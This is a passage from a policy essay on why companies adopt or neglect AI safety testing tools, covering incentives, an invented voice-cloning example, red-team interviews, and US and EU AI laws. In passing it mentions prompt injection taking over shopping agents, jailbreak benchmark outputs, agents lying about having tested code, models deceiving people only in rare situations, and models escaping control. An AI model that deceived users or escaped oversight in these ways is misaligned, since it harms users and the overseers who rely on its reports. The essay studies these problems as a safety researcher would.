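A company could run a red-teaming toolkit every week and still release the same faulty chatbot. To make the chatbot safer, the toolkit has to find a serious fault that the team would otherwise have missed, and somebody has to fix it. Most of the research above did not measure whether this happened. Chu and colleagues counted citations, and Witschey and colleagues asked about use. Facebook and Google went further and counted the faults that developers fixed.

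*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, ranging from checklists to software. Most of the evaluations measured usability, often with a few participants in a laboratory. They rarely measured effectiveness, which the review defines as a causal link between using the tool and the outcome it was meant to produce.

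The review covers only public documents, so some companies may have better unpublished evidence. But a team choosing a tool cannot use that evidence. Berman and colleagues point to education as a field that handles this better. The United States Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse judges the quality of studies of teaching methods so that schools can see which methods have good evidence.

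Making a tool easier to use can also spread its mistakes. A newcomer who gets an Inspect test running in ten minutes may not notice that, by default, the tested model grades its own answers. With a reassuring score, the newcomer then has less reason to ask anyone to read those answers.

More teams can use a tool while its overall safety benefit falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 100 teams use a difficult tool, and five of them find and fix a serious fault. An easier version attracts 30 more teams, who have less time and skill, and three of them fix a serious fault. Use has quadrupled, but the number of teams that benefit has risen only from five to eight. If four of the new teams see a clean report and cancel a human review that would have caught a serious fault, the net benefit falls to four teams, one fewer than with the difficult tool.

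Easy access also helps people who want to cause harm. JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark, published 1,803 replies that attackers had drawn from AI models. Chu and colleagues found that 940 of them were marked as successful attacks, including phishing instructions. The files were in plain text, and the repository carried no warning. Only two of the 31 benchmarks included suitable ethical guidance. The replies come from GPT-4 and older or weaker models, so they probably give attackers little they could not get elsewhere. A warning would not stop an attacker, but it might stop a careless student from passing the files on.

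### An experiment that would settle it

The case that good integration makes developers act on warnings is fairly strong. Integration worked at Facebook and Google after other arrangements had failed, and the developers' explanations make sense. The case that complements would lead a reluctant company to adopt AI safety tests is much weaker. Facebook and Google had already chosen their tools, and Deng and colleagues recruited people who already had a fairness problem. Apollo's account of why it adopted Inspect has the same limitation, since Apollo was already running evaluations.

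An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would recruit 200 companies that are building a chatbot or agent on someone else's model and do not regularly test it for safety. Every company would get the same free toolkit, and a randomly chosen half would also get the complements: an engineer to connect the toolkit, test data based on the company's own rules, a human-checked scorer, and a report format managers could understand.

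The experiment should also vary how much the companies want to test. Outside testers would examine half the products, again chosen at random, and tell each company about any serious fault they found. They would not examine the other products at this stage, so nobody would have to hide a known fault. The two random choices would create four groups of about 50 companies each: one with complements, one with a warning about their own product, one with both and one with neither. The researchers should assign whole companies to groups, because colleagues influence one another.

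After six months, the researchers would check which companies still ran the tests before each release and whether the results had ever changed a release. A separate team, not told which group each company was in, would then attack all 200 products with methods outside the toolkit. The number of serious faults it found would show whether the products had become safer, and the companies would receive the findings.

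If 10% of companies would test regularly without the complements and 25% would with them, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 100 companies in each group. It would need several times as many companies to detect whether the complements work better for those that have received a warning.

The work required is probably one reason nobody has done this. At the bank's invented rate of 372 hours per company, building complements for 100 companies would take about 20 people a year, though coding agents could now do part of the work. A large company could do it with less work by choosing at random which of its teams get the integration first. According to *What's DAT?* (2025), an article about measuring developers' productivity at Meta, big technology companies have run such experiments on their public products for nearly two decades, but still judge most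 internal developer tools by usage figures and feedback. Other researchers have assigned AI coding tools to developers at random, so the method is practical.

If the complements increased regular testing even among companies that had received no warning, that would be the first direct evidence from AI safety for Moore's explanation. If they made little difference without a warning, the main problem would be that companies saw too little reason to test. If testing rose but the final attacks found just as many faults, the toolkit would need work before anyone spent more on spreading it.

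## What if developers do not want what the tool does?

Moore's model starts with a customer who wants a result and lacks something needed to get it. But a safety test can produce a result the customer doesn't want. Suppose a start-up sells software that clones a person's voice from a short recording. Its engineers will gladly test whether the cloned voices misread numbers, because customers complain about that. They may be less eager to test whether a fraudster could use the software to impersonate a victim's grandson. If the test shows that he could, the launch may slip by a week, and the company will have a written record that it knew of the danger. A fix would mainly protect people who aren't its customers.

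The same free toolkit could include both tests, with equally good instructions. The start-up would still have what Moore called a compelling reason to buy for the test of numbers, but it may have none for the test of impersonation.

### Benefits that nobody sees

People are often slow to take precautions, even ones that would benefit them. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) attributes this partly to delayed rewards. He was writing about addiction, but *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010), a chapter on preventive behaviour, describes the same problem with low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance.

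The reward is also uncertain. Many people who buy flood insurance, for example, never have a flood. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023) calls the outcome of successful prevention a "non-event". If the voice company fixes its software and no fraud follows, the engineer who asked for the test has little to show her manager, who may reasonably wonder whether anyone would have tried the fraud anyway.

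Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen add that prevention is harder to encourage when people have to keep doing it. A homeowner installs a burglar alarm once, but a team has to run its safety tests before every release.

These problems weaken most of the five attributes that Rogers thought made innovations spread. *Exploring the Preventive Quality of Innovations in Adoption and Adoption Intention* (Kuperstein Blasco, 2023) studied preventive innovations in construction and energy. It found that their relative advantage is less tangible, that their benefits are hard to try out or observe because they are delayed, and that the link between cause and effect is hard to follow. An engineer can quickly find out whether a free testing tool runs, but can't quickly find out whether it will prevent an accident.

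Preventive measures can spread slowly even when the evidence for them is strong. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, describes how Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four English ships bound for India in 1601. Those sailors stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other ships had died of scurvy by the middle of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus fruit until 1795, though it readily accepted new ships and guns. Rogers blames the delay on competing remedies and the low standing of James Lind, a naval doctor who ran another successful experiment in 1747. The sailors at risk presumably had little say in the decision.

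Generous support does not always help either. In a Peruvian village of 200 families, a health worker spent two years urging people to boil their drinking water, and visited 21 families 15 to 25 times each. Eleven families started boiling their water. Most villagers believed that boiled water was only for the sick, and one housewife thought that poverty and hunger were worse threats than animals too small to see. Rogers faults the health worker for explaining germs instead of finding out what the villagers cared about. A toolkit's developers could make a similar mistake by answering every team's reluctance with another tutorial.

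Some evidence suggests, however, that prevention can appeal to people. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen surveyed 284 people on a Finnish electricity company's website about renting a solar panel in a shared park or buying solar electricity. They had expected prevention to put people off, but respondents who thought solar power helped to prevent climate change were more willing to sign up. This belief predicted willingness better than any other factor in the study.

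The respondents chose to take part and said only what they intended to do. Solar power also produces electricity straight away, whereas a safety test may produce nothing but a clean report. Still, the benefit of preventing climate change goes mostly to other people, so the result suggests that some customers will act for others' sake. This may be harder for a company than for a householder, because its managers have to justify the expense to investors.

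### Costs that fall on other people

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when it fails.

His main example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The European banks therefore had enough money for security products and their complements, but no reason to use it well until the losses had grown too large to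 ignore.

Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer user might happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine, but would probably not pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that machine to attack Amazon. Economists call such a cost to outsiders a negative externality, and *Information Security Economics* compares the owner of an insecure computer to someone whose coal fire pollutes the neighbours' air. Companies behave in much the same way. *Internet Security*, by Tyler Moore and Anderson, describes utilities that save money by sending control messages over the internet. This can make a failure more likely, and customers bear most of the cost of a failure.

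A week's delay could also cost the voice company much more than a week's sales if an early lead in its market can turn into lasting dominance. In such markets, Anderson considers it "perfectly rational behaviour" to release a product first and repair it later.

The company can charge more for a well-tested product only if customers can recognise one. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which 100 good used cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. AI products may have a similar problem, since a careful company and a careless one can both put "rigorously tested" on their websites.

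### When is a free tool worth using?

A simple inequality brings these costs and benefits together. A team that considers only its company's interests will adopt a testing tool if

q · a · s · L + R − K > C

- *q* is the chance that the tool finds a serious fault the team would otherwise miss.
- *a* is the chance that the team then fixes it.
- *L* is the loss that everyone together could expect if the fault stayed in the product.
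- *s* is the share of that loss that falls on the developer.
- *R* is any other return from testing, such as a sale to a customer who asks for test results.
- *K* is the cost of knowing about faults, such as a delayed launch or an awkward written record.
- *C* is the tool's full cost, including the work of finding or building its complements.

The left side of the inequality is the benefit the team expects from testing. Better complements mostly reduce *C*. The table applies the inequality to the voice company's two tests, using invented numbers.

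| | Misread numbers | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a fault, *q* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of fixing it, *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer's share of the loss, *s* | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Total loss, *L* | $1 million | $10 million |
| Other returns, *R* | $0 | $0 |
| Cost of knowing, *K* | $0 | $3,000 |
| Benefit to the developer, before *C* | $20,000 | −$2,500 |
| Expected loss avoided for everyone | $50,000 | $500,000 |

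Moore's explanation fits the test for misread numbers. The test is worth $20,000 to the company, which bears 40% of the loss through refunds and cancelled contracts. The team will turn the tool down if it costs $40,000 to set up and run, but will adopt it if someone supplies the missing complements and the cost falls to $5,000.

Impersonation could do ten times as much damage, but victims will seldom trace a fraud back to the company, so the company bears only a thousandth of the loss. The test saves the company $500 on average but costs it $3,000 in delay and trouble. The company would therefore reject the tool even if it were free and took no time to use, though testing would save society $500,000 on average.

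Besides reducing *C*, complements can raise *q*, through a more accurate scorer, and *a*, through good advice on repairs. But even if both doubled for the impersonation test, the company would save only $2,000, less than the cost of knowing. Some complements may even raise that cost, because a report that managers can easily understand would also be clear to an opposing lawyer.

Shifting a modest share of the loss to the company would have more effect. If the company bore more than 1.6% of the loss, instead of 0.1%, it would want to test for impersonation with the tool priced at $5,000.

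The cost of knowing also gives a company a reason to prefer weak tests. Suppose a test has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that delays the launch at a cost of $30,000, so *K* is $3,000. Finding the fault saves the company $5,000 on average, so each discovery leaves it $25,000 worse off. Now suppose a customer will pay $10,000 more if the company can show that it tests for impersonation. A free tool that finds a fault one time in ten is then worth $7,500 to the company, while one that finds a fault one time in a hundred is worth $9,750.

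Anderson saw something similar in the certification of security products. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated products that it intended to rely on. Under the later, international Common Criteria, the seller paid for the evaluation and had a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. A developer that chooses its own safety benchmark can likewise look for an easy one.

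Real teams do not make decisions with a formula, and nobody at the voice company would know that *s* was 0.001. Some engineers will test for impersonation because they would be ashamed not to, a motive the formula can count only as part of *R*. But the formula does show that researchers cannot estimate the benefit of better complements from a survey of unused tools unless they also ask what the teams stand to gain or lose from the tools' results.

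### What 161 studies of industry practice found

Researchers have asked people in industry about such obstacles many times. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI, a broad term that covers fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety. The review includes papers published up to August 2025. Deng, Balayn and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed studies that had collected evidence from people working in industry.

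Use of toolkits seems to have grown. Studies before 2022 consistently found that practitioners knew little about tools such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, but studies since 2023 have found teams using these tools and adapting them to their own work. Practitioners praised the toolkits because they no longer had to build everything from scratch, which supports Moore's view that people adopt a tool more readily when it leaves them less to do.

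Attitudes changed over the same period, so the tools may not be the only cause. One researcher in the review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. More companies also created specialist jobs in responsible AI. Researchers who interview these specialists will hear more about toolkits, even if other developers use them no more than before.

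Deng and colleagues also counted how many papers mentioned each of the main barriers:

- *Low priority.* More than 120 papers reported that companies put responsible AI behind other development work. Leaders often resisted it when it would cost money or delay a launch.
- *Missing knowledge.* More than 120 found that practitioners lacked the necessary expertise or training, including some whose job was responsible AI.
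- *Poorly tailored tools.* More than 100 described tools, guidelines or policies that were too general for the product or the stage of development.

Missing knowledge and poorly tailored tools are gaps in the whole product, while low priority suggests that the company does not much want the result. The counts, even when added up across the papers, do not show whether complements matter more than demand or about the same.

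A single paper can report several barriers, and at least 80 must have reported both low priority and missing knowledge. The counts also don't measure how much each barrier matters. Every developer in a study might complain about a confusing manual and still refuse to run the tests after someone rewrote it. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the 161 papers, and only two papers used controlled experiments. Interviewees who describe a barrier can only guess what they would have done without it.

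The barriers also cause one another. A company that cares little about safety testing will not pay for training, so its engineers will report that they lack knowledge. High costs can make testing a low priority. According to the review, people at start-ups recognised the value of checking their models for bias but had little time for it while their companies were struggling to survive. Cheaper complements might help those companies, even though a researcher would record their problem as low priority.

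Deng and colleagues call weak organisational support perhaps the most salient challenge, and nearly every paper mentioned it in some form. This is an informed judgement, and it fits the idea that demand is often the main problem. However, most of the studies concerned older, predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to companies that build generative AI.

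In one survey in the review, the American public gave transparency, accountability and privacy more weight than AI practitioners did. Even developers who take responsible AI seriously may therefore choose different tests than the people their systems might affect would.

### Pressure on red teamers

*Organization Matters* shows how a company can have a red team without wanting it to find much. It reports interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with red teamers. They included employees of technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers.

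Eleven had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on them, because the tools were inaccurate or did not suit their work. This complaint fits Moore's model, but other problems had more to do with what employers and clients wanted.

Red teaming usually began after developers had finished the software, sometimes just before release, when any serious flaw was expensive to fix. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should "let the blue team win". A win for the blue team, which defends the system, would save everyone trouble later. Another contractor's team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop, and the defenders could not repair the flaw.

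*Organization Matters* calls this organisational resistance, meaning that a company refuses to make the changes a serious finding requires. Resistance makes knowing about a fault more burdensome and fixing it less likely. A better tool would not have helped the weather team, which had already found the flaw.

The study describes organisational inertia as a separate problem, in which the red team finds few faults because of how the company arranges the work. Red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to attack it in predictable ways. One manager told his testers to use their imagination and avoid published attacks, since the engineers would already have defended against those. He may have been wrong about the defences, and nobody would find out if the testers followed his advice. Inertia therefore lowers *q*, though the company can still truthfully say it has a red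 team.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said that violations were common in the industry and that regulators would probably pursue the worst offender, so the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant. The engineer added that the safest company would sacrifice its customers' experience.

Several of the most vivid accounts come from only one or two people. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience of red teaming, and only one was a product manager, so the study mostly lacks the managers' side. A manager who stops a test may have a good reason that a junior contractor does not know about. The interviews show that companies sometimes discourage their own red teams, but they do not show how often this happens.

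The study suggests starting red teaming earlier, when changes take less work and developers are less attached to their design. That could make learning about a fault less disruptive, even if the company's values stay the same. If the voice company tested for impersonation in the first month, fixing a fault might take two days instead of delaying the launch.

### Faults that developers want to find

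Someone who builds testing tools could fairly object that all this makes developers sound more reluctant than they are. Practitioners say that lower effort would persuade their teams to do more, and Deng and colleagues cite 11 studies in support of this. They also report requests for tools that explain which test to use and fit into existing work. These requests for complements come from people who already care about the subject, but an easier tool may be all such people need to persuade their manager.

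AI safety also overlaps with what companies already want. If a bank's assistant invents a refund policy, the customer suffers and the bank has to deal with the complaint. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and takes over a shopping agent, the developer will probably lose the customer whose money the agent spent. Developers have a reason to find these faults even if they have no interest in safety as such. Many of the incidents that Gao and colleagues sorted involved unreliable systems, so the overlap is probably large.

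A toolkit's developers can use this overlap by selling safety as quality or security. A company may have no budget for AI safety but already have a security team that can run prompt-injection tests as part of its normal work. The argument works best if it starts from the company's own worries. One woman in the Peruvian village boiled her water every morning because she had a sinus infection and local custom prescribed boiled water for the sick. Boiling the water protected her even though she didn't know it killed germs.

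Red teamers are often badly placed to make this argument. *Organization Matters* notes that designers who study users can present an ethical concern as a business concern by using evidence of what customers dislike. Most of the red teamers had little contact with users. When asked whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers, such as teenagers or the platform's consumers.

The overlap also helps explain why Infer did so well in code review at Facebook, because the faults it found could crash the company's own app. Its success is good evidence that integration helps when developers want to fix a fault, but weaker evidence that it helps when the fault mainly hurts other people.

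Selling safety as quality has its own drawback. Deng and colleagues warn in their review that arguments from profit can turn responsible AI into a branding exercise, and they describe companies that adopted ethical practices only where these suited the business. A team that accepts a toolkit for the sake of quality can leave the other tests switched off. In the invented example, once the voice company has paid $5,000 for the toolkit, the impersonation test costs nothing extra to run, but running it still leaves the company $2,500 worse off.

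### Safety tests with no such overlap

Quality and security testing protect a product's users and owner, but they do little to protect outsiders when the product does what a user asked. The table gives examples.

| What the test checks | Who loses if the fault remains | Overlap with quality or security |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bank's assistant quotes the right fee | The customer and the bank | Strong |
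| Whether hidden instructions can take over an agent | The user and the developer | Strong |
| Whether an agent lies to its user about its work | The user, and sometimes others | Partial |
| Whether a chatbot encourages unhealthy dependence | The user, slowly | Weak |
| Whether an agent will help its user commit fraud | The user's victims | Almost none |
| Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon | The public | Almost none |

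Tests for misuse overlap least with what developers want. A fraudster who wants a convincing fake voice is a customer, and he may go to a competitor if the software refuses him. Refusing misuse can also make the product worse for honest users, such as an actor who has to prove her identity before she can clone her own voice. Many application developers have little commercial reason to improve their results on AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful tasks. The developers Gao and colleagues surveyed tested less for misuse than for bad model behaviour, though the difference was small.

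Dependence is a different case, because the person harmed is the user. The developer of a companion app may gain if the app makes a lonely person more reluctant to see friends, since he spends more time in the app. Ordinary quality measures, such as satisfaction ratings and hours of use, could improve as the harm gets worse.

Safety and commercial interests overlap more on deception. Apollo Research tests for scheming, which no customer wants, and a company that pays for an agent to write software will be angry if the agent lies about having tested the code. But customers will mostly notice frequent, clumsy lies. A model that deceives people only in rare and important situations could pass every quality test, so its developer would need a reason other than customer complaints to look for the problem.

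For the largest harms, a developer can bear only a small share of the loss, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a start-up worth $20 million contributed to a $20 billion disaster, it would bear at most 0.1% of the loss, even if a court held it fully responsible. A frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars has far more to lose, which may be one reason it tests for such dangers and a small application developer does not.

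Frontier developers do run tests with almost no overlap, including tests of whether a model could help someone attack a country. Some of their staff believe in the work, and a public disaster would damage the whole company. A small company that builds on a frontier model may assume its supplier has already dealt with these dangers, as some of the developers Gao and colleagues interviewed did. But the supplier cannot test a product it has never seen. It might know that its model refuses to write a ransom demand, but not that a customer has connected the model to software that can read one aloud in a child's voice.

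## Can laws and customers create the missing demand?

The voice-cloning company would turn down an impersonation test even if it were free, because strangers bear the losses from fraud and a bad result delays the launch. A law, a customer or an insurer could give it a reason of its own to test. But in late 2026 the American laws cover only a few very large companies, which mostly test already, and the European Union has postponed its main rules for application developers. Outside pressure also tends to reward a company for having a test report, whether or not the test was any good.

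### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

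| Law | When it applies | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and transparency reports; report serious incidents within 72 hours; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
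| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | The same duties as in New York, plus an annual independent audit |

A framework has to explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do to prevent one. With each new model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Neither New York nor Illinois prescribes a test or a pass mark, so the company decides how thoroughly to test its models.

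A covered company must follow the framework it publishes. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest covered company, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Companies have little commercial reason to test for some of these dangers, so the laws address a gap in demand for testing.

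However, the companies these laws cover were already doing much of this work. The New York State Senate noted that the major developers had voluntarily adopted such frameworks, but complained that not all of them disclosed enough. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than an earlier bill the governor had vetoed. These laws probably do more to stop large developers from abandoning their tests than to make any company start testing.

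The other two states have no equivalent to Illinois's audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from developers' own reports to independent verification. But the auditor checks whether the company met the law's requirements and followed its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass while its model remained dangerous.

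The EU's AI Act reaches more companies. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

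That chapter applies only to the few developers with the most advanced models. CSET considers it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects them to test. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must work out how each major risk could arise, design their tests around that analysis, and have independent evaluators test the model too. They may skip the independent evaluators if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they cannot find anyone qualified.

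Application developers fall under the AI Act mainly if they sell a "high-risk" system, such as one that identifies people by their faces. The rules for these systems cover problems such as bias, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by certain existing product-safety laws. Most systems on sale by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

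One new EU rule already applies to small developers. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from them and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union expects safeguards to "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the problem. To demonstrate that, a developer would probably have to test its own system by attacking it.

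The market fails to create this kind of demand because the victims are usually not the developer's customers. The ban is days old, so nobody can yet say how much testing it will cause.

The voice company is too small for the American laws to cover, and no single fraud with a cloned voice would cause close to $1 billion in losses. In Europe, the company must mark its audio as synthetic and obey the ban on sexual material, but neither rule requires it to test whether a fraudster could use its product to impersonate someone's grandson.

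### What a customer's contract adds

A customer can ask for tests that no law requires. In their review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues found four arguments that practitioners thought would win support for responsible AI: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and regulation. Two of the studies, Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and Schor and colleagues (2024), found that work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once teams could show that customers wanted it. German developers interviewed by Habiba and colleagues (2025) said that client demands and regulation had led to formal requirements for such explanations.

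Some leading companies set responsible-AI criteria for the software they buy, and check that AI tools meet certain risk thresholds before using them. This is fairly good evidence that customers can change what developers do. But customers benefit directly from an explanation, and may care less about a test that protects strangers.

Some customers do have reason to care. Suppose a bank wants to use the company's voices on its telephone line. Fraudsters already use cloned voices against the bank, so it will sign only if the company can show that it tests for impersonation. The contract would earn the company a $30,000 profit.

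In the earlier inequality, the contract adds $30,000 to *R*, the other returns from testing, so the benefit of the impersonation test rises from −$2,500 to $27,500. The table shows the company's gain or loss after paying *C*, the tool's full cost.

| | Tool costs $40,000 with complements | Tool costs $5,000 with complements |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | −$42,500 | −$7,500 |
| Contract worth $30,000 | −$12,500 | $22,500 |

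The company adopts the tool only if it has both the contract and the cheaper complements. A programme supplying complements to companies like this one would fail if their customers didn't want the test. A rule requiring the test would also fail, or drive the company out of the market, if complying cost more than the business was worth.

A fine has the same effect as a contract if the company expects enforcement. If a company faces a 3% chance of a $1 million fine for not testing, running the test is worth $30,000 to it.

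Customers have more influence when they ask for the same thing, because a shared standard can let several contracts together pay for work that one alone would not cover. If three banks each offered a $30,000 contract and accepted the same test, the company would gain $47,500 even if the tool cost $40,000. If each bank insisted on a different test at that price, the company would spend $120,000 to earn $90,000.

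### What an insurer would pay for

Insurers might also create demand for testing. An insurer that pays for AI failures should want its customers to prevent them, and it could offer lower premiums to companies that test. It also sees claims from many companies, so over time it could learn which tests predict losses. This case rests on reasoning, without evidence that insurers have changed how AI developers test, and insurance is not among the four arguments that practitioners named.

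Insurance can also weaken the incentive to test. The test for misread numbers saves the voice company $20,000 on average. If an insurer covered all those losses and charged every customer the same premium, the company would save nothing by testing. A discount of up to $20,000 for tested software could restore the incentive and leave the insurer no worse off.

For impersonation, the insurer would offer very little, because the test would save it only $500 in claims. Insurers pass on only the responsibility that the law already gives a company. If courts made the company pay for 10% of the harm instead of 0.1%, the same test would save the insurer $50,000, and the insurer might well refuse to cover a company that did not run it.

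An insurer has more reason than other outsiders to care how well a test works, because it pays when the test misses a fault that leads to a claim.

### Paying for the report

The bank's contract pays the company for running a test, whatever the test finds, which makes a weak tool attractive. The example above assumes the tool finds a serious fault one time in ten. A tool that finds a serious fault only one time in a hundred would cause fewer delays, and with the same contract it would be worth $29,750 to the company instead of $27,500.

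A larger reward would not help. If the contract were worth $1 million, more companies would want to run a test, but the weak tool would still be worth $2,250 more than the thorough one. The weak tool may also be cheaper, which would widen the gap.

The bank could solve this by paying only for a test that works. Suppose its assessor plants a known weakness in a copy of the software, and the bank signs only if the company's test finds it. If the thorough tool finds such weaknesses 80% of the time and the weak one 8%, the test is worth $21,500 to the company if it uses the thorough tool and $2,150 if it uses the weak one. The bank would need an assessor who knows how to plant realistic weaknesses, and few customers have one.

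The Illinois General Assembly took some precautions against lenient audits. A developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must describe its methods in its report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. But the developer still chooses and hires an auditor every year, so an auditor that finds too many problems may expect to lose the work. Anderson saw the same weakness in the Common Criteria.

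AI practitioners in several studies said they feared that responsible AI was turning into a box-ticking exercise, according to Deng and colleagues. In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair, so the toolkit made it easier to produce a misleading report.

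Fairness testing remained improvised even under legal pressure. A few studies looked at finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Organisations there often formally required fairness testing, but they rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the right expertise.

In an older example from employment law, Lauren Edelman studied how American companies responded to anti-discrimination laws by building up professional human-resources departments. The laws were vague about what compliance meant, and courts came to treat a company's procedures as evidence that it had taken care, even if those procedures had not changed how it treated people. Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy law.

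If courts treated AI safety tests in this way, a clean report from a weak test could protect a company in a lawsuit. The company would then bear an even smaller share of the harm and have less reason to look for faults.

### Staff and budgets that outlast the paperwork

Supporters of mandates can reply that even box-ticking needs staff and a budget, which may later support better work. Privacy law is their best example. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and many said they had learned about it through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Privacy came first in each of four studies that compared how practitioners ranked different concerns.

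Regulation also gives employees an argument that managers understand. An engineer who wants to test for bias can present the testing as a condition of selling in a regulated market. This works especially well in a company that already has a legal and compliance department. Companies sometimes write policies and create specialist jobs because they expect a law, before anyone can enforce it.

This evidence shows more about awareness than about testing. Researchers mostly asked practitioners what they knew and valued, and according to many papers in the review, awareness often does not lead to skill or action. Some early studies found that practitioners took privacy seriously in software generally but did not connect it with AI. National culture may also explain part of the difference, since some German practitioners traced their companies' ethical rules to the country's tradition of works councils.

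Edelman's findings and the evidence on GDPR are compatible. A law can produce empty paperwork in its first years and also put people in jobs where they can later do something useful. Whether they do useful work probably depends on what regulators ask to see. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to show how they acted on the risks they found, since a company cannot meet that requirement with a clean report alone.

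The EU's postponement may lead companies to prepare later for the next expected law. A company that hired specialists in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 spent money that a slower competitor saved.

### A whole product for a regulated buyer

The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and the national oversight authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance more expensive than expected. In terms of Moore's model, legislators had created the demand before anyone had supplied the complements. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

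A company that buys a testing tool because of a law wants to show that it has complied. It needs three complements that matter less to a team testing for its own benefit: a map from legal duties to tests, an audit trail, and an assessor whose verdict others accept.

*Mapped requirements.* Somebody has to work out which tests to use for each legal duty. For the ban on sexual material, that might mean a set of attacks on an image generator, a scorer that recognises forbidden output, and a written explanation of why the remaining failure rate is considered low enough. Few small companies have both a lawyer and an engineer who could do this together. Bogucka and colleagues (2024) worked with AI developers and compliance specialists to design a template for assessing an AI system's impact. Deng and colleagues report that the template was praised for matching the AI Act's requirements and fitting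 into existing development work.

The audit trail has to make sense to a stranger, perhaps years later. In Illinois, an auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the company's premises and may forbid copying. The developer must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Inspect already logs every run, but a regulated buyer would also need to record which version of the model it tested, what it changed afterwards, and who approved the release if some tests failed.

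A fixed format would save work too. Illinois requires large frontier developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can check their claims more easily. The bank with the customer-service assistant had to spend 30 hours designing a report that its risk committee would accept. With an agreed format, it could spend most of that time on the tests.

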